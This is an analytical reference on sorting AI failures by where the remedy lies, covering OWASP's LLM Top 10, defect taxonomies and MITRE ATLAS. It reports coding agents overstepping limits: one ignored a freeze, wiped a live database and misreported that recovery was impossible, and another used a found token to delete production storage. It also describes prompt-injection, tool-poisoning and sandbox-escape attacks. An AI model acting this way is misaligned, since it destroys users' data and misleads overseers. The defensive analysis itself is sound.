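# Classifying AI safety failures by where the remedy must live

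## What failure taxonomies sort by, and the four layers where a remedy can sit

A failure taxonomy is a set of named categories with rules for assigning failures to them. Engineers have used such taxonomies for software defects and security holes for decades. Companies, standards bodies and academics now write them for artificial intelligence too, especially for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The failures they classify include false statements, deleted files, leaked passwords and help with crimes.

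Most failure taxonomies sort by what visibly went wrong. The best known in AI security, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE's ATLAS, list mainly weaknesses and attacks. An alternative is to sort by where the fix would go. For example, *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, a forum post, tags each failure pattern with a "cause type" meant to tell developers whether to fix the training data, architecture, context management, design priorities or dynamics of the interaction.

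What a taxonomy sorts by matters because people use it for several jobs. To count failures, they need categories that two people would apply the same way on the day a report comes in, which favours sorting by visible features. Deciding what to fix first requires a measure of damage, and assigning the work requires the name of a team. Reports to a regulator need categories that outsiders recognise and that stay the same from year to year, even after engineers rebuild the system. If a shop files every made-up answer from its chatbot under "hallucination", the usual word for a fluent but unsupported statement, it will get a good count, but the label won't help an engineer choose between retraining the model and editing a prompt.

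*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of measurement failures in AI systems, sorts failures mainly to route each one to the team that owns it, "rather than treating all failures as model problems". Each of its six classes matches a part of the system or the organisation: model weights, serving infrastructure, the code that joins the model to an application, evaluation, governance, and operations. The study also claims that a taxonomy has no operational value if it cannot drive repair. That is too strong, because an insurer pricing a policy can use a list of symptoms and harms without knowing who will fix each failure.

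### Five things a category name can describe

Take an invented case. A customer asks an online shop's support chatbot whether she can return a pair of opened headphones. The chatbot replies that the shop refunds opened electronics in full within 60 days. The shop has no such rule. (Real cases of invented facts come up later, under false statements.)

The *symptom* is what an observer sees before anyone knows why it happened, in this case a refund rule that appears nowhere in the shop's policy. An *attack* is something a person does on purpose to cause the failure. Nobody attacked this chatbot, but the customer could have produced the same symptom by pasting in a fake notice from head office. The *cause* is the condition that produced the failure. Perhaps the program never gave the model the policy text, and the model used a rule common elsewhere in retail instead. The *harm* is the loss and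 who bears it. The customer bears it if she posts the headphones back and gets nothing, and the shop bears it if it pays. The *remedy* is a change that would stop the failure, such as code that fetches the policy before the model answers.

Knowing one of the five is seldom enough to determine the others. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bug reports from four open-source agent projects (an agent is an LLM that works in a loop, calling software tools as it goes). Twelve of the bugs had the same trigger, an empty response from the model. Depending on how the surrounding program handled that response, five showed the user an error message, four crashed the session, and three continued silently to a wrong result. Classifying by symptom would therefore split these twelve bugs across three categories, even though they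 share a trigger. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) uses 385 faults in agent software to build separate lists of 34 fault types, 12 kinds of symptom and 12 kinds of root cause, then looks for combinations that recur.

Cause and remedy are the easiest pair to confuse. The forum post describes a pattern called "Citation Drift", in which accuracy on specific details declines as an answer gets longer, and tags it as an artifact of training. Even if that is right, the remedy doesn't have to be in training, since an application could look up every citation or keep its answers short.

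### The four layers

Sorting by remedy needs a list of places where a remedy can sit. Four will do.

The *weights* are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They belong to the provider, the organisation that makes the model. A typical change would be to train the model on questions about rules it has never seen and reward it for saying it does not know. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. A deployer often rents the model and cannot change the weights, though some providers sell a short extra round of training on a customer's own examples.

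*Scaffolding*, which engineers also call the harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an application. The application's developer controls it, whether the shop's own staff or a software vendor. A typical remedy at this layer is to change the code that looks up the refund policy.

*Deployment architecture* is what surrounds the running system: permissions, credentials, network access, isolation from other systems, and the points where a person must approve an action. A platform or security team usually manages it. That team could hold back every message that promises money until an employee has read it.

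*Institutions* are the laws, standards, benchmark rules, professional duties and company procedures that shape what people build and use. Legislators, standards bodies and managers control them. In the example, the shop's management could rewrite the refund policy.

Published work often uses fewer than four layers. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) divides an agent into the base model and everything around it. It uses "harness repair" to mean editing things like prompt templates, tool specifications and configuration files without changing the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues use a similar two-part division. It is worth dividing the surroundings into scaffolding and deployment architecture because the two give different guarantees. A prompt that forbids the chatbot to grant refunds works only as long as the model follows it. If the chatbot's account has no permission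 to issue refunds, it can't issue them, whatever the model writes. The boundary is less clear in practice, since one configuration file can hold both a prompt and a list of permissions.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses a different set of four levels to describe where failures arise: technical components, operational loops, the conduct of agents, and network and governance arrangements. A failure that arises at one level can have its remedy at another. For example, the paper describes agents that hand tasks down a hierarchy and, in some designs, break authorisation rules more often as the chain grows longer. This failure arises from the network of agents, but a permission check on each agent's tools might be enough to stop it.

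### When a layer can fix a failure, and when it must

The rest of this reference tests every case with its own working definition, which is not part of any standard. A layer *can fix* a failure if some change c confined to that layer brings the failure rate F(c) below a stated tolerance τ and reduces usefulness by no more than the largest acceptable loss λ. In symbols, F(c) < τ and U₀ − U(c) ≤ λ, where U₀ and U(c) are the usefulness before and after the change. A layer *must fix* the failure if it can and no other layer can. Without the limit on lost usefulness, switching the chatbot off would count as a fix for every failure.

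The shop's failure rate is the number of invented rules per 1,000 refund answers, and usefulness is the share of refund questions the chatbot settles without an employee. Before any change, the failure rate is 40 per 1,000 and usefulness is 80%. The shop wants a failure rate below 1 per 1,000 and will accept a drop in usefulness of at most 5 points, to 75%. The table gives hypothetical results for four versions of the shop. Each cell shows the failure rate, then usefulness.

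| Change | Policy revised weekly | Same wrong rule every time | Thirty countries' policies | Hardship requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: retrain the model | 15; 79% | 0.8; 79% | 22; 79% | 25; 78% |
| Scaffolding: look up the policy | 0.5; 78% | 0.4; 78% | 9; 77% | 12; 76% |
| Deployment architecture: an employee approves each answer | 0.6; 0% | 0.6; 0% | 0.8; 0% | 0.9; 0% |
| Institutions: rewrite the policy | 30; 80% | 0.9; 80% | 18; 80% | 20; 80% |
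| Best combination above the floor | not needed | not needed | 0.7; 76% | 6; 75% |

If the shop revises its policy every week, the remedy has to be in the scaffolding, on these figures. Looking up the current policy text fixes the failure. Retraining cannot keep up with the changes, and human approval reduces errors only by making the chatbot pointless.

In the second shop, the chatbot always gives the same invented rule, a 60-day refund, and a fix at any of several layers is enough. Retraining corrects this one error, and having the chatbot look up the policy also works. The shop can also decide to offer 60-day refunds, at some cost, which makes the chatbot's answer true. Since no particular layer has to supply the remedy, filing this failure under a single layer records a decision about cost and convenience.

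The shop with thirty national policies needs both the lookup and a retrained model. With the lookup alone, the model gets the right documents but still misreads the exceptions in them. Retraining alone improves its reading but doesn't supply the documents. Together, the two changes reduce invented rules to 0.7 per 1,000. In the last shop, the written policy doesn't cover customers who plead illness or bereavement, and even the best combination leaves 6 invented rules per 1,000. The shop then has to raise its tolerance, accept a much less useful chatbot, or send these requests to people.

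These verdicts depend on the thresholds as much as on the technology. If the shop tolerated 10 invented rules per 1,000, the lookup alone would be enough for the thirty countries, and a combination would be enough for the hardship requests. One successful change proves that a layer can fix a failure, but the claim that a layer cannot fix it also covers changes nobody has tried, so any verdict that the remedy must sit in another layer is provisional.

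Institutional remedies are hard to classify with this test because a law changes a chatbot's answers only when somebody complies by changing the weights, the code or the permissions. So an institutional change is enough by itself only when the rule itself was the problem, as with the 60-day refund, or when the change affects what people do with the output. A law that forces a provider to retrain its model counts as a combination of an institutional change and a change to the weights.

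The test uses failure rates because shares of total failures can mislead. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports something close to a trial with fixed weights, in which a small model gained scaffolding that included a summarising step and a correction step with access to the tools' documentation. Failures from over-long context disappeared, and mismatched tool parameters fell from 17.8% of all failures to 9.5%. Reasoning and planning errors rose from 26.4% of all failures to 34.2%. The paper explains that the model reasoned no worse, but the scaffolding had removed mechanical failures that had hidden its weak reasoning. Someone reading only the shares would conclude that the scaffolding had harmed the model's reasoning.

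### Orthogonal Defect Classification

Classifying faults by their repair is an old idea in software engineering. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme developed at IBM in which the programmer who corrects a defect also assigns it one of eight types, based on the correction. A function defect affects a significant capability and needs a formal design change. An assignment defect, such as a wrong starting value, takes a few lines to fix. Checking defects are failures to validate data before use, and timing defects call for better management of shared resources. The other four types are interface, algorithm, documentation, and build/package/merge, which includes version control mistakes.

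Each defect type points back to a stage of development. A function defect points to a problem in the high-level design even if a tester finds it in the last week, so the mix of types shows a manager where the process went wrong. In one pilot, function defects grew to almost half of all defects by final system testing, which called for reviewing the design before running more tests. The team had picked that component because they already knew its history was troubled, so the pilot shows that the warning was visible in the mix of defects but provides little evidence of how often such a warning would mislead.

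Chillarege and colleagues considered a more direct method, asking programmers where each defect entered the process, but rejected it. They wrote that such answers make "good opinion surveys" but do not measure anything, because the programmer has to step back and conjecture. A defect type, by contrast, describes work the programmer has just finished.

That strength is also why nobody can record the type until the fix exists. Before then, there may be three candidate repairs, each of a different type. *Automating orthogonal defect classification using machine learning algorithms* (Lopes, Agnelo and colleagues, 2020) divides the scheme's eight attributes by when they can be recorded. The person opening a report can state the activity under way, the trigger that exposed the defect, and the impact on the user. The target of the correction, the defect type, the qualifier (whether something was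 missing, incorrect or extraneous), the age and the source have to wait until the report is closed. The researchers trained classifiers on the text of 4,096 resolved bug reports from three database systems. The classifiers were less reliable on defect type and qualifier, which depend on the change to the code, but did well on the target, which is the nearest thing in the scheme to a remedy layer. That looks encouraging for predicting the layer from a complaint, though a database project has few places besides its own code where a correction could go.

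An AI taxonomy built this way has the same delay, so someone still has to sort incoming reports by symptom or trigger. It also records the repair a team chose, which may not be the only one available. If a team can edit prompts but cannot retrain the model, its records will list every failure as a prompt failure. It is also harder to tell whether an AI failure has been repaired. A programmer who adds a missing check can usually confirm that the defect is gone, but an engineer who edits a prompt may see the failure rate drop from 40 to 9 per 1,000 and then has to decide whether that counts as a repair.

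### One flaw at several levels of abstraction

An argument about classification in computer security bears directly on the four layers. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) holds security taxonomies to the standard of biology, which always puts two specimens of the same animal in the same category. It examines three schemes for classifying security flaws and shows that two flaws could each be classified in more than one way under all three. This happens because a flaw can be described at every level of abstraction. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The programmer would call this a missing length check, while the designer of the operating system might call it memory that lets incoming data run as instructions.

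The same is true of the refund rule, where four descriptions of the failure are accurate and each suggests a remedy in a different layer. The model made a claim it had no grounds for, which suggests changing the weights. The application sent the model a question without the document that answers it. A security engineer would see that unreviewed text went out in the company's name, and a manager would see that nobody maintained the policy.

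Bishop later worked on two solutions. *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) breaks each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions" instead of assigning it to a single category. Its hypothesis is that preventing the conditions prevents the vulnerability, even one that nobody has discovered yet. *A Model for Vulnerability Analysis and Classification* (Engle and Bishop, 2008) keeps the categories but defines the layers of abstraction first, then builds a classification on them and tries it on buffer overflows.

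Breaking a failure into conditions also explains why the four shops had different results. If an invented rule requires two conditions together, such as a missing document and a model that guesses, removing either one prevents it, so a change at either layer can fix the failure. If either condition is enough on its own, both must be removed, which takes changes at both layers. With language models, these conditions are matters of degree, so removing one usually lowers the failure rate without bringing it to zero, and whether the failure counts as fixed depends on the tolerance.

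## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications lists descriptions from several of these levels together. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Web developers have long used its Top 10 of web application risks, and since 2023 it has maintained a second Top 10 for applications built on LLMs. The third edition appeared in August 2026. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, and Rock Lambros led the work, which OWASP (2026) credits to hundreds of AI security experts.

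The table lists the ten entries in order, with each one's rank in the previous edition in brackets. The mitigations are the main ones given in accounts of the 2026 text, including those by Respan (2026), which sells testing tools, and Infosecurity Magazine (*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The columns for kind and remedy layer apply the definitions given earlier, because OWASP doesn't label its entries by either. Some of these classifications are debatable.

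| 2026 entry (2025 place) | What goes wrong | What the name describes | Main mitigations | Remedy layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection (1) | Text, images or audio that the model reads change its behaviour | Attack | Least privilege; human approval of risky actions | Deployment architecture |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure (2) | Private data reaches someone who should not have it | Outcome | Least privilege on data sources; redaction of outputs and logs | Deployment architecture, scaffolding |
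| 3. Excessive Agency (6) | The system can do more than its task needs, and does damage | Missing control | Fewer and narrower tools; minimal permissions; approval steps | Deployment architecture, scaffolding |
| 4. Supply Chain (3) | A third-party model, dataset or package is compromised | Component | Signatures, file hashes and other integrity checks | Deployment architecture, institutions |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning (4) | Someone corrupts data that a model learns from or retrieves | Attack | Data governance; isolation; anomaly detection | Weights, deployment architecture, institutions |
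| 6. Unbounded Consumption (10) | Requests exhaust the service or run up a huge bill | Missing control | Quotas, spending caps, timeouts, limits on agent loops | Deployment architecture, scaffolding |
| 7. Misinformation (9) | A person or program acts on a credible but wrong output | Outcome | Grounding in current sources; checking claims before acting | Scaffolding |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure (7) | An outsider extracts hidden instructions or tool descriptions | Outcome | No secrets in prompts; authorisation enforced elsewhere | Scaffolding, deployment architecture |
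| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (8) | Similarity search over stored documents returns planted or forbidden text | Component | A document store that checks each user's permissions | Deployment architecture |
| 10. Improper Output Handling (5) | Other software runs or displays model output unchecked | Missing control | Encoding output for its destination; keeping it out of database commands | Scaffolding |

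### Ten names of four kinds

By this count, two names describe attacks, three describe outcomes, three describe missing controls and two describe components. One event can therefore match several entries. EchoLeak, an exploit demonstrated by the security group Aim Labs, extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. The attacker's method was prompt injection, and the result was disclosure of sensitive information. If the assistant could also read more files than its job required, that would be excessive agency. All three labels would then be correct, and someone who had to choose one would record only part of what happened.

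*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview by a developer on a Taiwanese technology site, describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten entries in concentric rings by their part in an attack. The outer ring holds ways in for an attacker, the middle ring holds amplifiers that turn a small failure into a large one, and the centre holds impacts. Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Improper Output Handling are in the middle ring, with dashed outlines because each can belong to more than one ring. For example, a compromised tool can be both where an attack begins and the excess power that makes it harmful. The diagram does not show who should fix each problem.

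Before opening the document, Eric predicted that the mitigations for about seven of the ten entries would rely on three defences: least privilege, authorisation checks in ordinary server code, and checks on output before anything uses it. After reading every mitigation, he counted six, or six and a half if poisoning counts as half. In those six, the defences protect the path of a single request through the system. Supply-chain and poisoning problems don't fit this pattern because they corrupt models or data that persist between requests. Neither do Unbounded Consumption, which drains a budget, and Misinformation, which depends on somebody's trust.

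His count agrees fairly well with the table, where deployment architecture appears in eight rows and scaffolding in six. The weights appear in only one, partly because OWASP writes this list for people who build applications on models they can't retrain. A list for model providers might contain the same ten risks but recommend quite different remedies.

No single layer covers the whole list. Lambros, one of the list's leaders, wrote an assessment for Zenity, a company that sells software for monitoring and blocking agents as they run, and graded its product against the ten entries. The product detects and blocks prompt injection, disclosure in outputs, and dangerous output, and it blocks some misuse of tools. For supply chains, it can only take inventory. Lambros marks four entries as partly covered, including poisoning and misinformation, and unbounded consumption as not covered. This is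 one vendor's account of one product, but a vendor has little reason to understate its coverage.

### How OWASP built the ranking

Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn a consensus. One quarter was still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

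The vote and the incident data agreed well on Sensitive Information Disclosure and on Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third. They differed most on Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents, and finished seventh. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences work.

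The published order can't come from a weighted average of the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second on both would score 2 and overtake it, and the reported agreement on Sensitive Information Disclosure suggests that it came close to that. Either the method uses something finer than ranks, such as the size of each entry's lead in the vote, or the leaders made an allowance for the defence effect. In the second case, the defence effect would be an input to the ranking it is supposed to explain.

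Good defences could plausibly explain why few injection incidents are recorded, but the incident count can't confirm it. Teams also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks still appear often in the record. Unless someone measures defensive effort separately, any low count can be attributed to good defence and any high count to real danger. Logs of blocked attempts would help, since they should show many attempts for each success if attackers try injection constantly and seldom get through. Companies with weak defences should also suffer more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones, and successes should rise sharply when testers switch off the defences on a copy of a working system.

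Prompt injection's low count may be a result of how incidents are labelled, and this should be ruled out before considering other explanations. If a poisoned email makes an assistant send out private files, a classifier that gives each incident one main label may well file it under disclosure, because the report describes the leak. The injection would then go uncounted even though nobody had defended against it. Reviewers could check this with little work by giving each incident in a sample of the 6,639 as many labels as apply and counting how many involved an injection at any step. If a large share of the disclosure cases did, the low count comes more from the categories than from the defences.

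The choice of databases could matter as much. A vulnerability database records flaws in particular products, so it would rarely include a chatbot's wrong answer, while a database of AI harms naturally would. Misinformation's rank in the incident data therefore depends on how many records came from each source. Although the exact size of the gap between the vote and the incident evidence means little, the gap is still a reason to look harder at wrong answers, especially now that an agent may act on them.

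### Two deleted databases

Of the ten entries, Excessive Agency comes closest to specifying its own remedy. It covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused that output. OWASP divides it into three types. Excessive *functionality* means a tool can do things the task doesn't require, as when an extension meant for reading a mailbox can also send mail. Excessive *permissions* means the account behind the tool has too much access, as when a program that only needs to read a database can also delete from it. Excessive *autonomy* means a high-impact action goes ahead without anyone confirming it.

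Two well-known accidents show how the division works. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the applications its agent builds. By Lemkin's account, he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

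The second accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the agent deleted both in nine seconds. Crane said he had created the token to manage web domains and had not known that it could delete storage.

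In the Replit case, excessive functionality is the weakest of the three explanations, because an agent that builds applications has to create and drop database tables. Its permissions were excessive, since it had access to the live database when its work needed only a test copy. Giving it a separate development database would have stopped the deletion, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced an automatic separation of this kind. The agent also had too much autonomy. It could ignore Lemkin's freeze because the freeze was only an instruction. If the platform had enforced the freeze in code, the command would have failed.

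The PocketOS deletion was also a permissions failure, but the excess permissions belonged to a credential nobody had meant the agent to use. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token out of any file the agent could read. Requiring a person's confirmation would also have worked if that person read the request before agreeing. Backups in a separate account would not have prevented the deletion, but they would have limited the harm to some lost hours. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* similarly recommends limiting the permissions of a shopping agent, which should be able to read the products table but not insert, update or delete anything. It adds that the database should enforce this limit through the permissions of the account the agent uses.

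All these changes are to the deployment architecture, but different parties control them. Replit controlled how its databases were separated. In the PocketOS case, the customer decided where to leave the token, and the hosting company decided how much a token could do and where to keep backups. Assigning a failure to a layer therefore narrows down the kind of change required but doesn't always identify who should make it.

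A better model could have prevented each of the deletions. One that respected the freeze would have left Lemkin's database alone, and one that stopped to ask about the credential would have left Crane's intact. But a remedy has to work across all sessions, and the acceptable rate of wrongful deletions is very low. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a live database once in 100,000 sessions, and its users start a million sessions a month. They would lose ten databases a month, and retraining that prevents nine in ten of these mistakes would still leave one. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete reduces the number to zero for every database accessed through that account, as long as the agent can't find a second credential, as it did at PocketOS. This restriction probably makes the agent only slightly less useful, because deleting live data is a rare part of the work and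 a person can do it.

### Harang's criticisms, and what became of them

Rich Harang, who works on LLM security and contributed to the first edition, wrote a detailed critique of the previous edition, *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He was glad the list existed and praised the entries on prompt injection and output handling, but complained that titles, threats and mitigations often didn't match.

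Harang would have renamed Excessive Agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege". The 2026 edition keeps the old name, and NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese technology company, finds that the entry rose three places with little new in its text. Harang's name would show the remedy to anybody who reads only the headings. It fits functionality and permissions, which make up most of the entry, but it fits autonomy less well, because autonomy also calls for an approval step. A payments agent, for example, needs permission to make payments, and it can still send a ruinous one if nobody has to approve large amounts.

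Harang also thought that misinformation was "not really strictly a security issue", though developers should know about it. The 2026 text partly answers him by defining the risk through its effects, as output credible enough to influence a decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. A security team has reason to care when a false bug report leads an agent to change production code. A chatbot that misstates a refund rule is less clearly a security problem, because no attacker took part and no access control failed. The criticism therefore holds for much of the category, but whether it should count against the list depends on whether "security" covers harm without an adversary.

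His objection to Sensitive Information Disclosure has become stronger. In 2025 he found that the entry confused leaks of training data with leaks of user input, and with an older attack that, as far as he could see, didn't involve generative AI. The 2026 entry is wider still. According to Respan, it includes tool arguments, reasoning traces, logs, embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent text for search) and even the timing of responses. The rule for all of them is to treat each as an output and protect it accordingly, but the engineering differs from case to case, so a team that thinks it has dealt with this entry may have covered only a fraction of it. Lambros notes that Zenity's product can stop a leak in an answer but does nothing about training data that a model has memorised, or about side channels such as timing.

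OWASP partly addressed Harang's criticism of the entry on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. He had argued that the title System Prompt Leakage was misleading because the danger lay in believing that the prompt was secret. In the new entry, Hidden Context Exposure, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the hidden context, but the title still refers to the leak rather than the mistake of relying on secrecy. Harang had also suggested breaking up the entry on vectors and embeddings. OWASP kept it and gave a clearer reason, which is that some of these attacks exploit the mathematics of similarity search and work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. The entries on poisoning and supply chain still overlap, as he had pointed out, because a tampered model from a public repository fits both.

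OWASP's defenders can fairly reply to much of this that the list exists to raise awareness and rank priorities. Ten memorable names serve that purpose better than a strict scheme that people would forget. OWASP also describes its documents as guidance, and they have no legal force. In 2026 the project resisted adding categories, arguing that thin new ones would fragment the list for no gain, and put attacks hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection.

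The reply works better for awareness than for ranking. The items in a ranking should be alternatives, and an attack is not an alternative to the leak it causes. A voter worried about injected instructions that steal data could support either entry, so the order of the two will depend partly on which one such voters choose. Respan also points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline whatever their status, but the numbering changes between editions. "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a company that counts findings by number will see a false trend. An appendix in the new edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE's ATLAS.

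### Wilson's case for looking outside the model

*The hardest AI security problems ...* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a column in which Steve Wilson draws on the new ranking to argue that the hardest problems are now outside the model. He recommends read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. The 2026 edition gives similar advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

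This reflects experience with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and a careless program runs it. Programmers largely solved the problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the data is never run as a command. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection had seemed largely avoidable with enough care, as SQL injection was. It turned out not to be, because an LLM receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Wilson thinks attackers are improving faster than models are learning to resist. The later section on prompt injection covers how far training can reduce it.

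Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Lambros writes for another. Companies that sell controls for a model's surroundings benefit from the view that the work needs to be done there. OWASP (2026) named four more security companies as sponsors in its announcement promoting the list. These commercial interests are a reason to want other evidence for Wilson's view. The two deletions support it, and a year and a half before the new edition, Harang wanted OWASP to put security controls outside the LLM at the top of its advice on system prompts.

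Permissions restrict what a system can do, so they help most with harmful actions. They do little about a wrong answer that a person believes. For example, a support chatbot with no tools can still cost a customer money by giving a wrong answer. This limits the argument, because Misinformation ranked near the top of the project's own incident record.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects for a different reason. He told ReversingLabs that "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an agent with few powers can't find and repair its own security gaps. He expects companies to respond to OWASP's advice by adding more and more approval steps, although nobody can approve in advance behaviour that an agent generates anew on each run. He would rather they focused on detecting failures quickly, tracing their causes and adapting. His warning about approval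 steps is sound, since people who face hundreds of requests a day stop reading them. But fast feedback can't replace a permission limit when the failure is irreversible. At PocketOS the damage was complete in nine seconds, and by then the only useful remedy was a backup stored elsewhere.

### Why agents have a list of their own

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The 2026 LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and downstream effects. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* argues that agents need separate treatment because they carry out actions, choose tools as they go, and keep memories that an attacker can corrupt. They also improvise around rigid rules, so a policy written for a fixed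 sequence of steps may not cover what an agent does.

Some of the agentic entries have no real counterpart on the older LLM list, which describes a single model inside a single application. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication concerns messages that agents send one another, and Cascading Failures concerns an error that spreads from one agent to the next. Separate lists also keep the LLM list at ten entries and useful to the many companies whose chatbot only answers questions.

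The boundary is harder to apply to actual failures. A coding agent that deletes a database is plainly an actor, so the PocketOS accident would belong on the agentic list, perhaps under Tool Misuse and Exploitation or Identity and Privilege Abuse. But Excessive Agency, which is on the LLM list, describes the accident at least as well. OWASP links the entries to each other and advises people to read both documents. An engineer who starts from the remedy has less to look up, because a token that can't delete storage prevents the accident under any of the three headings.

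## MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy of attacks

ATLAS classifies attacks on systems that contain AI by what the attacker does. It follows the same plan as ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. Both are published by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government and is best known to security teams for ATT&CK. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations. The mitigations matter most here because they might let a defender look up a remedy by attack.

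### Tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations

A *tactic* is what an attacker wants at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A *technique* is a way of achieving that, and many techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. For example, an attacker who wants passwords may read them from an agent's configuration file. A *case study* records one attack as a sequence of techniques, each with the tactic it served. ATLAS lists *mitigations* separately and links them to the techniques they counter.

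ATLAS has 16 tactics. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, notes that 14 of them come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a company's network towards an AI system looks much like any other intruder. The two new tactics are AI Model Access, which ranges from querying a public chatbot to holding a copy of its weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a substitute model to practise on.

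The ATLAS catalogue is growing fast. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported 112 techniques and sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques and sub-techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. The July release had 37 mitigations and at least 67 case studies (MITRE, 2026).

Each technique also has a maturity level. *Feasible* means that it has worked in research, *demonstrated* that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and *realized* that a real attacker has used it. Of the 22 case studies numbered CS0045 to CS0066, all added in 2026, 18 are demonstrations by researchers and four are incidents, so CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems" is somewhat overstated. The collection is a good guide to what can be done to an AI system, but not a sound basis for estimating how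 often each attack happens.

### What MITRE added for agents

The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them aimed at agents. They include planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its own tools to send data out. MITRE developed them with Zenity, whose product Lambros graded against the OWASP list. In October and November MITRE added eight mitigations for agents, covering permissions, human approval, memory, isolation and checks on what passes between components. In the same period it added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to another. MITRE notes in the tactic's description that agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

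Much of the early 2026 material concerns OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. This brings ATLAS close to sorting by remedy, because a step that many attacks share is a good place for a defence.

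Four OpenClaw case studies from February show how this could work. Researchers got in through a control panel exposed to the internet, a poisoned add-on, a malicious link and a web page with hidden instructions. Each time, the assistant's computer ended up running their commands. A list sorted by entry point would put these attacks in different categories, but limiting what the assistant can run would reduce the damage in every case. The attacker must not be able to change that limit. In the malicious-link attack, researchers stole an access token and used it to turn off the confirmation step and escape the isolated environment, because both protections were settings that the token could be used to change.

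ATLAS sometimes divides a technique finely enough to rule out a remedy layer. In July 2026 MITRE split the poisoning of agents' tools into three sub-techniques, according to whether the attacker corrupts the tool's description, its code or the responses it returns. Corrupted code does harm even if the model never reads a malicious instruction. In one real incident, someone published a package that impersonated the email service Postmark, kept it harmless until it passed 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied every email to the attacker. Retraining the model could not have stopped this, because the model only called the tool to send an email and the tool's code did the copying. Better training might help against a poisoned description, which works only if the model follows it.

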